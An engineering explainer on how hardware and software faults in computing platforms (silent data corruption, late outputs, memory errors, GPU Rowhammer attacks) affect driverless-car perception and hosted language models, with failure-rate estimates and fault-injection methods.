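# Keeping an AI system trustworthy when its computing platform fails

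## What a computing platform is and how it can fail

A computing platform is everything an AI function needs to run: processors, memory, system software, power, network connections and often services in a distant data centre. The AI function is the trained model together with the task it performs in a larger system, such as detecting pedestrians or answering customers' questions. Some safety guidance uses "platform" more broadly. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022), for example, applies the word to a whole self-driving car or a whole medical diagnosis application. The narrower meaning is more useful for examining what happens to a model when the platform it runs on fails.

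A computing platform can also fail without crashing. An error in a chip can make a good model produce a wrong answer, and a correct answer can arrive too late to be useful. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from the British defence research laboratory Dstl, gives the example of a vehicle that decides to change direction three seconds after it has hit a tree.

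### One camera image through a driverless car

*On Designing Computing Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Tang and Liu, 2020) describes the computers inside the driverless shuttles of the start-up PerceptIn. The path of an image through these computers is easy to follow, though the design is several years old and the shuttles never exceed 20 mph.

An FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure after manufacture, triggers a pair of cameras at the same instant, because even a small timing offset spoils the estimate of distance. The FPGA passes the images to a PC, where a graphics processor (GPU), which does many simple calculations in parallel, estimates depth and runs the neural network that finds objects. Meanwhile, the FPGA works out where the vehicle is. The PC's central processor (CPU) uses these results to plan a path and turns the path into commands. The commands travel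 over the CAN bus, the shared line on which a vehicle's controllers exchange messages, to the unit that drives the vehicle.

*Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses *Hydra*, a research car at Wayne State University, as its typical example. Hydra also has a drive-by-wire system between the computer and the bus, separate controllers for steering, throttle and brakes, and a power distribution system for the computer. A fault in any of these can keep the car from issuing a brake command even when it has correctly detected a pedestrian.

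Perception in the PerceptIn shuttle takes 77 milliseconds, during which a shuttle at top speed covers about 70 centimetres. When the engineers also ran localisation on the GPU, the two jobs competed for it and perception took 120 milliseconds, even though nothing had broken.

The neural network may also account for very little of the total delay. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports a median time of 59.5 milliseconds from camera to motor signal on a model car. The network used 2.5 milliseconds of that, and moving data took up most of the total. The car ran on a printed track of about three metres by three, so the proportion may not hold for a road vehicle, but it is a good reason to look for failures beyond the chip that runs the model.

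### One request through a hosted language model

A hosted language model runs on its provider's servers, and the user's device only sends text and displays the reply. The request travels over the internet to a data centre, where routing software assigns it to a pool of servers. These servers may use different chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists three families of chip that run the company's model Claude, from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Two people who send the same question may therefore get answers from different hardware.

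Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, lay out what happens next:

1. A CPU cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. In the prefill stage, a GPU processes all the tokens of the prompt, produces the first token of the answer and fills the key-value cache, a store in GPU memory that holds the context of the conversation.
3. In the decode stage, the model takes the token it has just produced, together with the cache, and computes the next one. It repeats this until the answer is complete.
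4. A CPU turns the tokens back into text.

A program called a serving framework runs these steps for many users at once. Large models do not fit on one chip. Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more, so even picking the most probable next token requires the chips to exchange and sort numbers.

A language model's decode loop feeds each token back in as input, so one wrong token can make everything after it drift, as Huang and colleagues point out. A corrupted cache stays in use for every later token of the answer. In a driverless car, by contrast, one spoiled camera frame may have no consequence, because a fresh image arrives about thirty times a second.

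### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure is wrong service to the user.

A defective memory cell in a GPU is a fault, which stays dormant as long as no program uses the cell. When the key-value cache occupies that cell and a stored number comes back wrong, the wrong number is an error. If the error changes the answer, the service has failed. Many errors cause no failure, because a program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

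Whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If a GPU in a car returns a wrong number, the GPU has failed, but at the level of the car this is a fault, and the car may still brake correctly. Designers of fault-tolerant systems accept that components will fail and try to keep those failures from making the whole system fail.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault happens once and goes away. The usual example is a bit flip, in which a stored or computed binary digit changes value. A high-energy particle can cause one. A permanent fault remains until someone replaces or disables the part. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in model training, traces permanent faults to manufacturing defects that escaped testing, to latent defects that become active early in a chip's life, and to wear. An intermittent fault comes and goes,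 often with conditions such as temperature, load or the pattern of data in memory.

Papers don't all use "intermittent" in the same way. *LLM-PRISM* treats intermittent behaviour as one sign of a permanent defect, while Avižienis and colleagues use the term for both transient hardware faults and hard-to-reproduce software bugs. The practical differences are clearer. Repeating a calculation removes the effect of a transient fault, but on a chip with a permanent fault the repeat can produce the same wrong number. An intermittent fault may disappear during the workshop test and return on the road.

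### What reaches the rest of the system

A car's brake controller has no access to the inside of the GPU. It only receives the GPU's messages, if they arrive. So it helps to sort failures by what the receiving component gets when deciding how the system should respond.

| What arrives | Driverless car | Hosted language model |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The perception computer crashes and sends no list of objects | The connection drops and no reply comes |
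| Late output | The brake command comes after the gap has closed | A safety check returns its verdict after an agent has acted |
| Wrong value with an alarm | A memory check reports that it could not repair an image | The server returns part of an answer with an error code |
| Wrong value without an alarm | The list of objects omits a pedestrian | A fluent answer contains a wrong sum |

Missing output is usually the easiest failure to notice, except when the output freezes rather than stops. Avižienis and colleagues count any service whose output stops changing as halted, so a frozen camera picture is a halt. The picture still arrives on schedule, and on an empty road it looks much like a live one.

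A response is late when it misses its deadline. *Rise of the Autonomous Machines* (2021) describes a design in which the car needs a new control command every 10 milliseconds and, without timely perception, would be "essentially driving blindly". Average speed is a poor guide to whether a system meets such deadlines, because a computer that is fast on nearly every frame can still be slow on the one in which another car cuts in. Measurements in *COLA* (2023), a study of delays in highly automated vehicles, suggest that these rare slow responses, known as tail latency, are the key factor in driving safety.

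When an alarm accompanies a wrong value, the receiver can at least discard the value, request it again or fall back on something else. But a detector that reports a failure when none has happened has itself failed, and it can stop a car that is working properly.

When hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Software bugs can have the same effect, and these unreported failures are the hardest kind to deal with in AI systems.

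### Why a silent wrong value is hardest for AI

A corrupted number in a payroll program often breaks a rule that someone can write down, such as that the columns must add up or that a month must be between 1 and 12. Few such rules exist for a trained model. Its internal values have no individually specified correct range, and its outputs are sometimes wrong even when the platform works, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of a broken platform.

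*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from vLLM, a widely used serving framework. The model had to calculate the total for a food order of two subs at $7.50, two bags of chips at $1.50 and two cookies at $1.00, plus a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. On a reference implementation, it correctly answered $29. On vLLM, it listed the prices correctly but then added 15, 15 and 15 and gave a total of $100, although even those wrong figures would have come to $59 with the fee and tip.

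The error came from a bug in how vLLM handled attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier text, but anyone who has used a language model would take it for the model being bad at arithmetic. The bug cut the model's accuracy on one standard benchmark by nearly 30% without raising an error or warning, and developers misdiagnosed it for months. The researchers could expose this software fault by comparing the two implementations step by step, but that comparison can only diagnose a fault after it has happened, and someone has to suspect the platform first.

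Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that corruption from faulty hardware can behave like harmless numerical noise, though they studied training, not live service. Engineers at Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing user reports of degraded answers from normal variation in feedback.

Asking a model the same question twice is a weak check for platform faults, because hosted models normally choose each token partly at random and can give different answers even when nothing is wrong. Huang and colleagues had to switch this randomness off before they could attribute a changed answer to an injected fault. The model's own confidence score is also a weak check. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that neural networks can be confident and wrong, and a score computed on the same faulty chip as the answer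 is no more trustworthy than the answer.

### Platform failure and model error

In principle, engineers can tell a platform fault from a model error by running the same model on the same input, with randomness off, on a platform known to be healthy. If the mistake disappears, the platform caused it; otherwise the model did. The remedies have little in common. More training data will not repair a faulty memory chip, and a second computer running an identical copy of the model protects against a crash but repeats the model's mistakes.

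Rounding errors are a grey area between software and hardware faults. Gu and colleagues attribute about 19% of the silent errors they studied to rounding in low-precision arithmetic, with no logical mistake in the code. The Safety Critical Systems Club classifies differences in numerical precision between development and operational hardware as hardware misbehaviour. That seems right, since the deployed system no longer computes what its developers tested.

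The separation matters less for the parts of a system that receive the output. The Club notes that even the best model is wrong far more often than conventional safety-critical software. The surrounding system therefore has to tolerate wrong outputs anyway. For example, a check that rejects impossible steering angles works regardless of what caused them.

### Four claims that make up trust

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", meaning that one system relies on another and somebody has accepted that reliance. They call a system dependable if its service can justifiably be trusted. For a platform failure, the justification consists of four claims that an engineer can test.

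1. **The system prevents a wrong output or withholds it.** An engineer can flip bits in memory on purpose and count how many wrong results get out.
2. **The system signals the loss.** The receiving part, or a person, learns that the service has stopped or deteriorated, early enough to use the information.
3. **The system reaches a safe state or stays in one.** A safe state is a condition in which it can remain without unacceptable risk. Standing still is not always such a condition: the Safety Critical Systems Club gives the examples of a car that has stopped in a motorway lane or on a level crossing.
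4. **The system takes no action for which it has lost the basis.** A car that no longer knows what is beside it does not change lanes. An AI agent that never received the reply to a payment request does not assume that the payment failed and send it again.

The claims can conflict. Withholding every doubtful output satisfies the first claim, but in a fast-moving car it also removes the steering commands, which violates the third. No system meets the claims for every conceivable fault, so each claim needs a stated list of the faults it covers.

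How a system meets these requirements depends on whether it can safely stop. A fail-stop system ceases to act after a failure. For example, a language model server may end a request and return an error code instead of text when it detects an unrepairable memory error, and the user loses a little time. A fail-operational system continues the essential service. Aircraft cannot stop in flight, so avionics engineers run several computing channels in parallel to let the others carry on when one fails. Degraded mode is between the two, and a system in this mode continues with reduced function or speed. A shuttle that has lost its cameras but still has short-range radar might drive to the kerb at walking pace, provided its designers had established beforehand that radar alone was enough for that.

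## Listing the failures and estimating how often they occur

To list an AI platform's failures, the designer starts by tracing the path of data such as a camera image or a prompt. The designer then works out what each component would pass to the next if it stopped, slowed down or returned a wrong number. Working layer by layer helps because each layer has its own typical causes of failure and usually has some protection already.

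| Layer | Typical causes | Visible effect | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units | Manufacturing defects, wear, too little timing margin | Often none; sometimes an impossible value or a crash | Stress tests before use, repeated calculations, removal of the device |
| Memory | Particle strikes, weak cells, deliberate disturbance | None if the hardware repairs the error; otherwise the program stops | Error-correcting code, spare memory rows |
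| Links between chips and servers | Loose connectors, faulty cables or switches, congestion | Retries, slow output, a job that hangs | Checksums with retransmission, time limits, spare routes |
| Power and cooling | Supply disturbances, failed fans or pumps, faulty power management | Lower clock speed and late output, or many machines down at once | Backup supply, temperature limits |
| Drivers, firmware and compilers | Bugs, mismatched versions, changed number formats | Crashes, a device that stops responding, or the same wrong value on every machine | Staged updates, comparison with a reference, resets |
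| Scheduling and overload | Two tasks competing for one chip, more requests than capacity | Late output, rejected requests | Reserved resources, queue limits |

Arithmetic units are the least protected part of an accelerator. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have fewer built-in checks than memory and links.

The main check on memory is error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let the hardware correct small errors and detect some larger ones. The version in Nvidia's A100 GPU corrects one wrong bit in a unit of data and detects two. Three or more can go undetected, and the hardware may change them to a different wrong value while trying to correct them. ECC can also miss a single wrong bit. At ByteDance, Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose memory flipped one bit in a stored number without triggering ECC.

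A fault in one layer often shows up in another. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. When communication with the unit that regulates power and clock speed failed on the A100 GPUs, a memory-management error followed 88% of the time, which usually ended the user's program. An engineer who looked only at the last message in the log would start by investigating the wrong layer.

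Shared equipment needs its own entries because it can produce a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts together. In an earlier version of the same paper, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) counted eight outages of the whole Delta system over 855 days. Networks caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and power fluctuations during a tornado one. GPU errors caused none, so a list of only chip faults would have missed all eight.

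The list should also include gray failures, in which a component keeps working but performs badly. A health check that only tests whether the component responds won't detect these failures. According to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, gray failures caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and those caused by hardware can last much longer. A training job only loses time, but a system with deadlines can miss them for more than an hour even though every component is still running.

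Sharing a chip can have the same effect, as it did in the PerceptIn shuttle when localisation and perception competed for the GPU. The Safety Critical Systems Club wants designers to show that tasks sharing hardware don't interfere with one another and that the AI function will always get enough resources to finish in time. Some chips can also switch between operating modes, and one has 15. If the timing depends on a particular mode, the system has to set that mode at the start and keep it.

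### Different numerical precision

A model can also give different results on two platforms even when both are working correctly. Developers often train and test on large data-centre chips, then deploy on smaller ones that store numbers with fewer digits.

The 16-bit number format bfloat16, common in AI, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. But if the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. The result depends on the order of the additions as well as on the format. Many chips reduce the problem by keeping running totals in 32 bits, though not all hardware does this in the same way.

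The Safety Critical Systems Club tells designers to consider that a GPU can give varying results even if the algorithm has no random step. One cause is that a GPU performs many additions in parallel, and their order can vary between runs. Most of the resulting differences don't matter. But if a detector reports a pedestrian only when its score exceeds 0.5, a shift from 0.501 to 0.499 means it no longer reports the pedestrian.

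Every unit of the product has the same altered arithmetic from its first day, and only the inputs determine whether it is exposed, so a failure rate per hour makes no sense for this entry. The same goes for software bugs, including those behind Anthropic's serving problems in 2025. Rates suit faults that strike individual devices at random, and it's best to mark those entries on the list.

### What data centres have recorded

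For several years the standard reference was Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, from a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 rate was almost four, so the rate seems to have fallen by roughly 40%, if both runs counted interruptions the same way.

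The causes listed for the newer run add up to 678 interruptions. GPU memory caused 22.9% of them, and devices on PCIe, the connection inside a server, caused 18.0%. Communication timeouts caused 9.0%, faulty GPU calculation 7.4%, and software bugs 7.1%. Silent corruption and other numerical problems caused 5.5%, slightly more than network switches and cables. Cooling caused two interruptions. Faulty calculation was the leading cause until Meta addressed specific faults and began to isolate malfunctioning GPUs aggressively, so a ranking like this partly reflects what the operator has already fixed.

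The estimated failure rate also depends on what the operator counts. Operators may take a server out of service because of a confirmed hardware failure, poor performance or caution, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU training cluster. Counting removed servers would therefore overstate the number of broken ones.

Multiplying a rate by the number of devices gives a first estimate for a larger system. *MCCL* cites an example in which each network link fails once in five years, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs can expect its first failure in less than half an hour. Five years is about 44,000 hours, and dividing by 100,000 links gives 26 minutes. But scaling Meta's 2.3 interruptions up to 100,000 GPUs predicts one about every 50 minutes, whereas Salpekar and colleagues report one every 18 minutes at that size, and *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of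 about 30 minutes. A cluster that big spans several buildings and has network layers that smaller ones lack, so a rate measured on a small cluster probably underestimates how often a large one fails.

#### Memory errors and crashes

The Delta data are useful because they give rates per GPU. Cui and colleagues found that an A100 had a memory error that ECC could not correct once every 283,271 hours, or about 32 years, and that the newer H100 had one every 88,768 hours, or about ten years. At that rate, a server with eight H100s would have one every 15 months.

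Most of the difference comes from memory size, which is 96 gigabytes on these H100s and 40 on the A100s. Per gigabyte, the time between errors was only 24% shorter on the H100s. The H100 figure is based on only 24 errors in 146 days, early in the life of those machines, so it could change considerably.

When such an error occurs, the GPU terminates the program that was using the faulty memory and marks the row for replacement with a spare. On the H100s, these mechanisms kept the GPU usable in 92% of cases, but the user still lost the running program. In one incident in November 2024, a job failed 11 seconds after the memory error, and the server stayed out of service for 19 hours.

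Downtime belongs on the list next to the failure rate, since a rare failure can still cause a long outage if recovery is slow. Delta's GPU servers were available about 99.3% to 99.4% of the time, or nine to ten minutes of downtime per day on average. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering hosted language models from hardware failures, cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2–5% at IBM. Many of those failures required vendor repair, so an operator can't count on getting the part back quickly.

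Crashes had a different pattern from memory errors. Delta's A100s logged 3,857 errors in a small co-processor that takes over driver work from the CPU, and more than 99% of these put the GPU in an error state. The H100s logged three over a much shorter period. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to better drivers and tighter integration of the CPU and GPU. As a result, hardware errors were the main cause of failed jobs on the A100s, while memory errors were the main cause on the H100s. A failure list should name the hardware generation and the driver version, because the ranking of failures may change if either does.

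#### Why one fleet's rate may not fit another

*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares memory errors on Delta and two other American supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter, using logs that cover 67.77 million GPU-hours on 10,693 GPUs of the same generation. The rate of uncorrectable errors on Polaris was more than 2,500 times the rate on Delta.

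Much of this probably comes from bursts. Polaris logged 39,144 uncorrectable errors in one day. On Delta, 112,656 of the 173,936 errors that ECC corrected in the whole study occurred on one day. The first uncorrectable error stops the program, so later errors in the same burst do it no further harm. For a failure list, the number of separate episodes is more useful than the number of errors. Delta had only two uncorrectable episodes in 388 days of logs.

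The errors were also concentrated on a few devices, with fewer than 0.53% of the GPUs in each system reporting any uncorrectable errors. Zhu and colleagues found no strong correlation between the errors and temperature, power or utilisation. This suggests that a simple correction may not be enough to adapt a data-centre rate to a hot car, although a data centre covers a much narrower range of temperatures than a car does.

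### From incidents to a failure rate

Engineers usually express the rate of random hardware failures in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours of operation. The study at ByteDance makes a good example. Lei and colleagues ran a detector during the company's language-model training for 35 million GPU-hours and confirmed 18 incidents of silent data corruption:

18 ÷ 35,000,000 hours × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 514 FIT per GPU

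The average time between incidents for a group of GPUs is a billion hours divided by 514 and then by the number of GPUs. For 10,000 GPUs, that is 195 hours, or about eight days. For a server with eight GPUs, it is 243,000 hours, or about 28 years.

An average of 28 years between incidents may reassure the owner of a single server, but it shouldn't reassure a carmaker, whose fleet would contain many more GPUs. If 100,000 cars each had one such GPU and drove for an hour a day, the fleet would have an incident about every 19 days. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured the 514 FIT rate in cars.

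Eighteen incidents is also a small sample, though the estimate has bigger problems. If the incidents were random and independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 300 to 800 FIT.

**The count includes only detected incidents.** Only three of the 18 showed up as visible training failures, so without the detector the company would have calculated a rate one-sixth as high. The detector checked some operations only occasionally and others not at all, and it missed at least one more faulty GPU, which the researchers found by other means. All the GPUs had passed strict stress tests before they entered service, so the 514 FIT rate describes a screened fleet. A buyer who skips the screening should expect a higher rate.

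Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU that had already produced corrupted results, and only one run went wrong. The affected calculation failed only when the numbers were within certain ranges. A chip that serves a finished model runs a different mix of operations on different numbers, so the same defect could cause errors more often, or never.

**Thirteen defective GPUs caused all 18 incidents.** Every incident was reproducible on the GPU where it had occurred, at intervals ranging from seconds to days. So 514 FIT is an average over these few defective GPUs and many others that had no detected incidents.

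The last point changes how to interpret the 28 years. In a 2025 engineering post, Meta put silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. ByteDance's numbers are fairly close to this. If the 35 million hours came from a constant fleet of 10,000 GPUs, 13 defective devices would be one in 770. The company's large jobs use that many GPUs, though the fleet may have been larger.

If one GPU in a thousand is bad, about 0.8% of eight-GPU servers would contain at least one. Those servers could return wrong numbers several times a day, while the rest would never have this problem. Hardly any server would have incidents at the average rate of one every 28 years.

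The rate also changed over time. Thirteen of the incidents came in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as the company removed bad GPUs. If both halves had the same number of GPU-hours, the rate fell from about 740 to 290 FIT. A single constant rate would hide this improvement, and it would also hide a rise. An operator might see a rise in an ageing fleet, since Meta notes that some devices start to fail computational checks only after months of use.

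Meta's training data offer a rough cross-check. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 of their interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers. Assuming eight GPUs per server, their published rate implies about 57 million GPU-hours, which gives about 650 FIT. This is close to the ByteDance figure, but the match must be partly luck, because the two companies counted different things. *LLM-PRISM* cites an older figure in a similar range, six interruptions from silent corruption in the Llama 3 run, or about 290 FIT. It also cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models, but this can't be converted to FIT without the number of chips.

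For silent corruption, a failure list should give both the share of devices that are defective and how often a defective device produces a wrong result under the intended workload. The designer can use the share of defective devices to decide how much testing is justified before and during service. The error rate of a defective device determines how quickly the system has to detect one that passed testing. The ByteDance and Meta data give a fair idea of the share of defective devices, at least in data centres. Error rates vary so much between defective devices that an average is of little use, and a cautious designer would assume that a defective chip errs often.

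### Radiation

A FIT rate works best for failures caused by radiation, because particles hit chips at random. The electric charge a particle leaves in a circuit can flip a bit in any healthy chip.

Engineers don't have to wait years for such events. They can place a chip in a particle beam that delivers years' worth of particles in hours, and count the errors. Dividing the errors by the number of particles per square centimetre gives the chip's sensitivity, called its cross-section. The expected failure rate is

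failure rate = cross-section × particles per square centimetre per hour at the place of use

The same chip has a higher error rate in an aircraft than on the ground, and usually a much higher one in orbit. The error count in a beam test depends on which program was running and whether ECC was on, so a test with the real model is more informative than one with an idle chip. A beam test reveals very little about manufacturing defects or wear, so a chip that does well in the beam can still be defective.

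On the ground, defects now seem to matter far more than radiation. Meta reports one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that radiation traditionally causes. It gives no time period for either figure, so the two can be compared but not converted to FIT. At ByteDance, Lei and colleagues found no silent corruption from a transient event on a healthy GPU in 35 million hours. That result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 86 FIT, and with a higher rate for operations the detector rarely checked. For a car or a data centre, it seems reasonable to keep radiation on the list of failures, rely on ECC for the memory, and put most of the remaining effort into finding defective devices.

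### Deliberately induced memory faults

An attacker can also cause bit flips on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to write to. Researchers had known for years that the attack works on computers' main memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate it on Nvidia GPUs, in GDDR6 graphics memory. The induced flips reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%.

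Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes attacks published in 2026 in which bit flips in GPU memory can give an attacker control of the whole computer. After that, no check that runs on the same machine can be trusted, including any meant to detect a damaged model. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable, but could not compromise the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 cards they tried.

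Nvidia recommends switching on ECC, although this reduces memory capacity and speed, and not every GPU offers it. Another defence is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. It is often off by default, and Schneier reports that one of the 2026 attacks works even when it is on.

ECC may not be enough either. The first GPU attacks produced only tens of flips per memory bank, which ECC could handle. *GPUThor* (2026) presents a stronger attack aimed at GPUs with ECC. More flips make it more likely that several land in the same unit of data, which ECC can't reliably handle. ECC remains a sensible defence, but a designer shouldn't rely on it to stop a deliberate attack.

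None of these attacks has a meaningful FIT rate. A random bit flip can land anywhere in memory, and most places are harmless, but an attacker looks for the harmful ones and can choose when to strike. A long record without attacks is also weak evidence of future safety, because one new publication can suddenly make thousands of previously safe machines vulnerable.

The usual arithmetic for backup systems also doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because it assumes that computers fail independently. If two computers each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing independently during a trip, the chance of losing both is one in a trillion. But someone who knows how to attack the first can probably attack an identical second one with the same program.

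For faults that an attacker induces, the failure list gives the conditions that make the attack possible instead of the rate given for other failures. These attacks start with the attacker's own program running on the GPU, which is a realistic threat for a cloud GPU shared by several customers but much less so for a car computer that accepts only signed software. The entry should record who can run code on the GPU, what type of memory it has, whether ECC and the IOMMU are on, and who will recheck these answers when a new attack appears.

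## Measuring what a fault does to the AI's output

Many of the faults on a failure list never change what the AI produces. Engineers identify the ones that do by introducing faults on purpose and comparing the results with those of a healthy run. This method, called fault injection, gives the probability of a wrong output once a fault has occurred. To estimate the overall risk, engineers also need to know how often such faults occur.

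### The steps of an injection campaign

1. **Choose the fault model.** This is an exact description of what goes wrong, such as "one random bit flips in one stored weight". Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular input. A flipped weight stays wrong in every later calculation until someone reloads the model. A flipped activation is wrong only once, though its effects can spread.
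2. **Choose the place.** Random places give an average over the whole model. Fixing the layer or the bit position reveals where the model is weak.
3. **Choose the moment.** A fault can hit a language model while it processes the prompt, at the first token of the answer or at a later one. In a car, the same fault may be harmless on an empty road and dangerous close behind another vehicle.
4. **Record a reference run.** The engineer runs the input without a fault and with randomness switched off. If randomness has to stay on, a single comparison proves little, and the engineer needs many runs with and without faults.
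5. **Repeat the run with the fault.** The tool should confirm that it really applied the fault. Otherwise a fault that never took effect counts as harmless.
6. **Classify the result.**
7. **Repeat with new faults and new inputs.** The engineer restores the healthy model each time and finally calculates the share of each kind of result.

Four classes are enough for most purposes:

| Result | How to recognise it |
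|---|---|
| Masked | The output matches the reference run |
| Crashed | The program stops with an error or exceeds a time limit |
| Visibly broken | An output arrives, but a simple check would reject it, for example because one word fills the whole page |
| Plausible but wrong | The output looks normal but differs from the reference in a way that matters |

Researchers have to decide in advance which differences in the output matter, and they do so in different ways. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as silently corrupted if a single token differs from the reference. Huang and colleagues only check whether the final answer is right, so a reworded but correct answer counts as unharmed. In 2024, Meta proposed a standard measure, the parameter vulnerability factor, which is the probability that corrupting a given weight leads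 to an incorrect output. But users define "incorrect" themselves, so two published factors may not be comparable.

Injected faults can include delays as well as bit flips. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test rig for driving software that can also delay sensor data. If the delay is longer than the perception model tolerates, the rig treats the camera frame as lost. A test campaign that only flips bits would not cover the late outputs on the failure list.

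### One flipped bit in the number 0.5

A number in the bfloat16 format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If *e* is the exponent field read as a whole number and *f* is the fraction field, a positive number has the value

(1 + *f*/128) × 2^(*e* − 127)

For 0.5, *e* is 126 and *f* is 0. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes *f* to 1, and the value becomes 0.5 × (1 + 1/128), or about 0.504. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to *e*, and the value becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

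| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| One of the next six exponent bits | Between 2.7 × 10^−20 and 0.125 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |

Only one of the 16 possible flips produces a huge number. A layer of a neural network typically adds up thousands of products, so the sum hardly changes if one of them is slightly off or even disappears. But a term of 10^38 is far larger than all the others combined, so it makes the sum wrong, and the next layer receives that wrong sum as input.

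Nearly all the weights in a trained model are smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2^128, except that a weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or an invalid number. Roughly one random bit flip in 16 could therefore be disastrous, but even that flip has no effect if the model doesn't use the weight for the input it is given.

Chai and colleagues traced a real case of this in a GPU calculation with 32-bit numbers. One flipped bit changed 0.2 to about 6.8 × 10^37, and the error spread through later calculations until the model produced a wrong answer without triggering any alarm.

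### Faults in language models

Huang and colleagues built LLMFI, a tool that can inject a fault at a chosen layer and stage of a language model's processing. They tested three open models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B, which are small by current standards. The 13 tasks covered reasoning, languages other than English, mathematics and programming. For each question and setting, they ran the model ten times, flipping a single bit at a random place in each run. They flipped the bit either in an activation, to imitate a calculation error, or in a weight, to imitate a memory error.

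The average damage was modest, at most about five percentage points of accuracy. It depended strongly on the stage:

| Accuracy, average of three models | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.7% | 42.4% |
| Calculation error while processing the prompt | 82.8% | 40.2% |
| Calculation error at the first token | 79.5% | 38.5% |
| Calculation error at a later token | 83.7% | 42.0% |
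| Memory error at the first token | 83.1% | 37.4% |

In the yes-or-no task, the first token contains the answer, so a later fault can't change the score. The first token's high sensitivity is partly a result of this test format, but it also appears in the programming task, where the first token influences everything after it. Memory errors did more damage than calculation errors in that task, because a flipped weight stays wrong while the model writes the rest of the program.

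These averages combine faults with very different effects. With a flip in the top exponent bit, Phi's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell to 62.8%. With flips in other positions, it ranged from 80.5% to 92.9%. Since 92.9% is well above Phi's fault-free score of 84.0%, the results for individual bits must be very noisy. In one mathematics problem, faults at most points in the answer had no effect, but at two points they lowered accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Huang and colleagues suspect that such points are tokens on which the reasoning depends, such as a number in the calculation.

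The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number format. Models that used whole numbers of limited range were affected least, followed by those that used float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float16 has a smaller exponent field than bfloat16, so flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768 rather than about 10^38. Float32 has the same exponent field as bfloat16 but twice as many bits in total, so a random flip hits the top exponent bit half as often. This may explain why float32 did better than bfloat16.

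A fault has little measurable effect on a task that the model can't do anyway. On one multilingual test, the models scored little better than chance even without faults, and injecting faults hardly changed the result. An engineer who ran only this test might conclude that the models are very robust to faults.

#### Crashes

Changing a weight or an activation only changes a number in the model's arithmetic, but a fault in a real GPU can also change a number that the program uses as a memory address. To include such faults, Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the registers that individual GPU instructions use. They tested six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100.

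With one fault per run, an average of 21.7% of runs across the models either crashed or produced a changed output without crashing (a silent error). Most of these were crashes, typically caused by the program trying to use an invalid memory address. Crashes outnumbered silent errors by more than ten to one at nearly every bit position. The main exception was the top exponent bit, where a flip caused a silent error in up to about 24% of runs, compared with about 1% or less for the lower bits.

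A hosted service can handle a crash fairly well, because the crash is easy to notice and the service can repeat the request. In a car, a crash may disable the perception system while the car is moving at 60 mph. Injecting faults only into weights and activations would make the platform look more available than it is.

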